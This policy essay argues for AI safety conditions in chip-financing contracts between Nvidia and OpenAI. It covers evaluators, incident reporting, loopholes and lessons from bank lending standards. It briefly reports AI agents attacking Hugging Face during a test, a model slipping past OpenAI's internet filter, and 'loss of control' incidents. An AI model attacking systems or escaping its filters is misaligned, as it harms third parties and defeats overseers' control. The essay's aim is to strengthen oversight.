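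*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese financial journalist 卜, describes how OpenAI reviews a training run. The training team writes a safety case, and a colleague writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the case. OpenAI had introduced safety cases by November, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the new requirements slow down releases.

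OpenAI can still rewrite all of this whenever it likes. A contract would make part of it binding and give somebody a remedy.

### A sample clause

The following terms could go into an agreement between Nvidia and OpenAI on the second half of the Ohio site. The numbers are illustrative.

1. Before OpenAI takes a model past 10²⁷ training operations (a 1 followed by 27 zeros), an outside evaluator reads the safety case, tests the model and reports any serious problem. The evaluator has 14 days. The count includes every stage of the model's training.
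2. OpenAI tells the evaluator within five days of learning that a model has acted outside its permitted limits or that someone has stolen model weights. The evaluator informs Nvidia if the incident is serious.
3. If OpenAI skips a review, reports late or leaves a serious problem unsolved, the evaluator sends it a notice. OpenAI then has 60 days to put things right.
4. If it fails, Nvidia gives it no new guarantees or credit and buys no more of its shares until the evaluator confirms the repair. Existing guarantees continue.
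5. Only the evaluator can waive a breach, and it publishes its reasons.

An incident that OpenAI reports on time is not a breach. Otherwise, OpenAI would have a reason to hide it.

The size limit needs regular updating. If a processor performs 5 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 100,000 of them reach 10²⁷ operations in about 23 days. The 1.5 million processors that Nvidia expects in the first half of the Ohio site could reach that total in about a day and a half. A limit that covers a few runs in 2026 might cover dozens in 2029.

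The events of summer 2026 give a rough idea of how these terms might have worked. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking a hacking test, so a review of training runs might have missed the danger. The duty to report would have been more useful. If an earlier contract had contained these terms, the evaluator would have known by July 25, five days after OpenAI traced the attack to its agents, and Nvidia could have learned of it more than three weeks before signing the Ohio guarantees.

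In September, a model in a training run got past OpenAI's internet filter. OpenAI's engineers had not found the gap beforehand, but an outside reviewer might have. A five-day reporting deadline would not have stopped the model, only given Nvidia information for its next decision about credit.

The test also shows that OpenAI could finish a 23-day training run and start using the model long before the 60-day repair period ended. The evaluator should therefore be able to halt the run while OpenAI makes the repair. OpenAI's guidelines already provide for an automatic pause if nobody responds to an urgent alert in time.

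Nvidia and OpenAI would probably argue most about the definition of an incident. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI might never qualify for new credit if each of the 80 counted as a breach. But if it had to report only attacks as serious as the Hugging Face one, the evaluator would miss smaller failures that could have given a warning. It makes sense for the contract to require reports of many incidents and penalise only those OpenAI doesn't fix.

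### How the companies could get around it

OpenAI could avoid the limit on training operations by splitting its training among several models that each stay below it, or by having a partner train a model and then buying that model. The contract could count related models together and include training done by partners, but a model trained with a new method that needs fewer operations could still fall below the limit.

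OpenAI could also control what the evaluator sees. METR's first report from inside Anthropic shows how much this matters. METR spent eleven weeks there with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

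The public can also get a different impression than an evaluator does. In August, Anthropic stated in a public risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version that METR read, Anthropic thought it plausible that the factor exceeded two (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). If a contract had set a limit at two, a financier with only the public report would have seen no problem. The evaluator therefore needs the private version, even if Nvidia receives only the conclusion.

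A lab may also prepare a safety case mainly to satisfy the contract. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic wrote one safety framework for California's law and relies on another "for real", and that any lab could learn to game required reports. Gaming a safety case is harder if the evaluator can compare it with the documents engineers use every day.

The clause lets only the evaluator waive a breach, but Nvidia and OpenAI could still agree to change the clause. The contract could make that harder by requiring that a lender to the site also sign any amendment.

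Nvidia could also profit from enforcing the safety conditions. It might accept no repair except installing Sentry, its own safety monitor, which runs only on Nvidia processors. It might also offer to overlook a late report in exchange for a larger order. Lucent used its power over Winstar in a similar way. The contract should therefore specify the required result, such as stopping an escaped agent within a second, and let OpenAI choose the product. It should also forbid Nvidia from accepting money or orders in exchange for leniency.

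### What happened when banks tried this

Banks have put similar conditions into loans for more than twenty years. In 2003, ten banks launched the Equator Principles, a voluntary set of environmental and social rules for financing large projects such as dams, mines and pipelines. The fourth version took effect in 2020 and applies to project finance for projects that cost at least $10 million, and to some other loans.

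A bank that follows the Principles sorts projects by risk. An independent consultant reviews the borrower's plans for the riskiest projects. In the loan contract, the borrower promises to follow a management plan and to report on it at least once a year. If the borrower breaks that promise, the bank works with it to fix the breach. If the breach isn't fixed within an agreed grace period, the bank may use its remedies, which include declaring a default. The sample clause follows much the same sequence.

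The Equator Principles bind a borrower only through its loan contract, and the bank decides whether to enforce it. The Principles give people harmed by a project no right to sue the bank. *Banking on the Equator* (Scholtens and Dam, 2007) found that banks that had adopted the Principles had stronger social and environmental policies than banks that had not. This is weak evidence that the Principles changed any project, because banks with strong policies may have been more willing to join.

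The Dakota Access oil pipeline in the United States shows another limit. Several Equator banks helped finance it, despite protests by the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe over its water supply. ING, BNP Paribas and DNB sold their shares of the loan in 2017, but the pipeline opened that year. A financier that leaves loses its influence and may be replaced.

Sustainability-linked loans instead tie the interest rate to agreed targets, for example on carbon emissions. The borrower pays a slightly lower rate if it meets the targets and often a slightly higher one if it misses them. The adjustment is commonly a few hundredths of a percentage point. On a $10 billion loan, 0.05 percentage points comes to $5 million a year, which is too little to make a lab worth $840 billion delay an important model.

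The targets in sustainability-linked loans are often weak as well. *Are Sustainability-Linked Loans Designed to Effectively Incentivize Corporate Sustainability?* (Auzepy, Bannier and Martin, 2023) found that many loans only partly used measures that would give borrowers a credible incentive. *ESG Lending* (Kim, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) found that many borrowers disclosed little about their loan terms, and that these borrowers' sustainability ratings tended to fall after borrowing. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority warned in 2023 of weak incentives, low ambition and conflicts of interest in this market.

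An AI contract could easily have the same problem. A lab might promise to run 500 safety tests a year, which is easy to count but can be met whatever the results. A chipmaker also has a larger conflict of interest than a bank, because it sells chips to the lab it finances. For these reasons, a price adjustment is the least promising of the four options in the first table, and refusing a new guarantee is the most promising.

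### Who should hold the trigger?

A lender that doesn't sell chips would lose less than Nvidia by enforcing a safety condition. In August the financing structure of the Ohio project was not yet defined, according to Euronext, so lenders could still propose terms. Brookfield and the other firms in Nvidia's wider financing plan could do the same, because they had not yet signed final agreements. But a lender has little reason to watch the tenant closely if Nvidia has guaranteed its loan, so a lender that bore part of the loss itself would be a better enforcer.

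A truly independent verifier would have no loan to protect. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic also mentions early talks with Hugging Face about becoming an evaluator. Nvidia is buying Hugging Face and has invested in Anthropic, so once the purchase closes, Hugging Face's parent company would own part of the lab that Hugging Face might evaluate. A strict rule would have to cover an evaluator's owners too.

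Labs also currently choose their own evaluators. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but few organisations can work for nothing. Financiers could instead pay for evaluations through a common fund, and somebody other than the lab could assign the evaluator. A new standards body might make these assignments. According to Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set one up by early 2027. A body founded by labs would need safeguards against their influence.

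A government agency could do more than any contract, because it could act against a lab that doesn't need to borrow. In June, Amodei proposed mandatory outside testing, with an agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, according to The Decoder. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would also require embedded evaluators and limit how fast AI may improve itself. If such a law passes, financing contracts could refer to it. Until then, they could apply a similar standard to labs that want financing.

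Nvidia could also give decisions about safety terms to a committee of independent directors whose pay does not depend on sales. The committee would still have to serve Nvidia's shareholders, who profit from chip sales, so it would reduce the conflict only a little. It would mainly help by slowing down hasty waivers and recording the reasons for them.

Disclosure would be less burdensome. Nvidia could publish every safety term in its financing contracts, along with each breach and waiver, and still keep its prices secret. It now discloses far less, and blacked out even the tenant's name in the contract it filed for Ohio, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap*. Shareholders who want more disclosure also lost some help in August, when the SEC stopped settling disputes over which shareholder proposals a company must put to a vote, according to Universal Asset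 Owners.

Limiting the stakes that chipmakers can hold in labs would achieve the least. A 5% cap would not affect Nvidia's stake in OpenAI, and even a complete ban would not reduce chipmakers' profit on chips.

The most useful combination is probably a verifier that neither company can dismiss, a rule that automatically blocks new credit, and public notice of every waiver.

### Objections

If Nvidia, AMD and Google agreed on the conditions a lab must meet to get chips or credit, a court might treat the agreement as an illegal boycott under competition law. Amodei wrote in September that some kinds of coordination between labs are legally difficult and need government support. Each financier could reduce the risk by deciding separately to adopt a public standard. Banks have long done something similar with the Equator Principles, though unlike Nvidia, they do not dominate the supply of an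 input.

**Power over rivals.** Nvidia, which also develops AI models, could use a safety review to learn a lab's secrets or to delay a lab that is moving its work to Google's chips. The sample clause partly addresses this by having the evaluator keep the technical details and tell Nvidia only about breaches and serious incidents. Nvidia would also have to offer every lab the same terms. Labs that need its credit would still face conditions that richer rivals such as Google could avoid, an inequality that a law could fix but a contract cannot.

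A chipmaker has no special skill in judging whether a model is dangerous, but it does know a great deal about computing. A financing contract could therefore have the supplier or cloud company measure the size of a training run and leave the safety judgment to a separate evaluator. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) proposed a similar role for companies that provide computing power, which should keep records of their largest customers, verify what those customers do and help governments enforce the rules.

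Evaluators are scarce, though. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said of METR's team at Anthropic, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." METR's eleven-week study took about 27 person-weeks. If four labs each had three large runs a year and every review took that much work, seven or eight full-time people could do all the reviews. But an evaluator would need about fourteen people at once to finish one review within the sample clause's 14 days. The evaluator would do better to place a smaller team inside the lab from the start of the run, so that most of the work was finished before the 14 days began.
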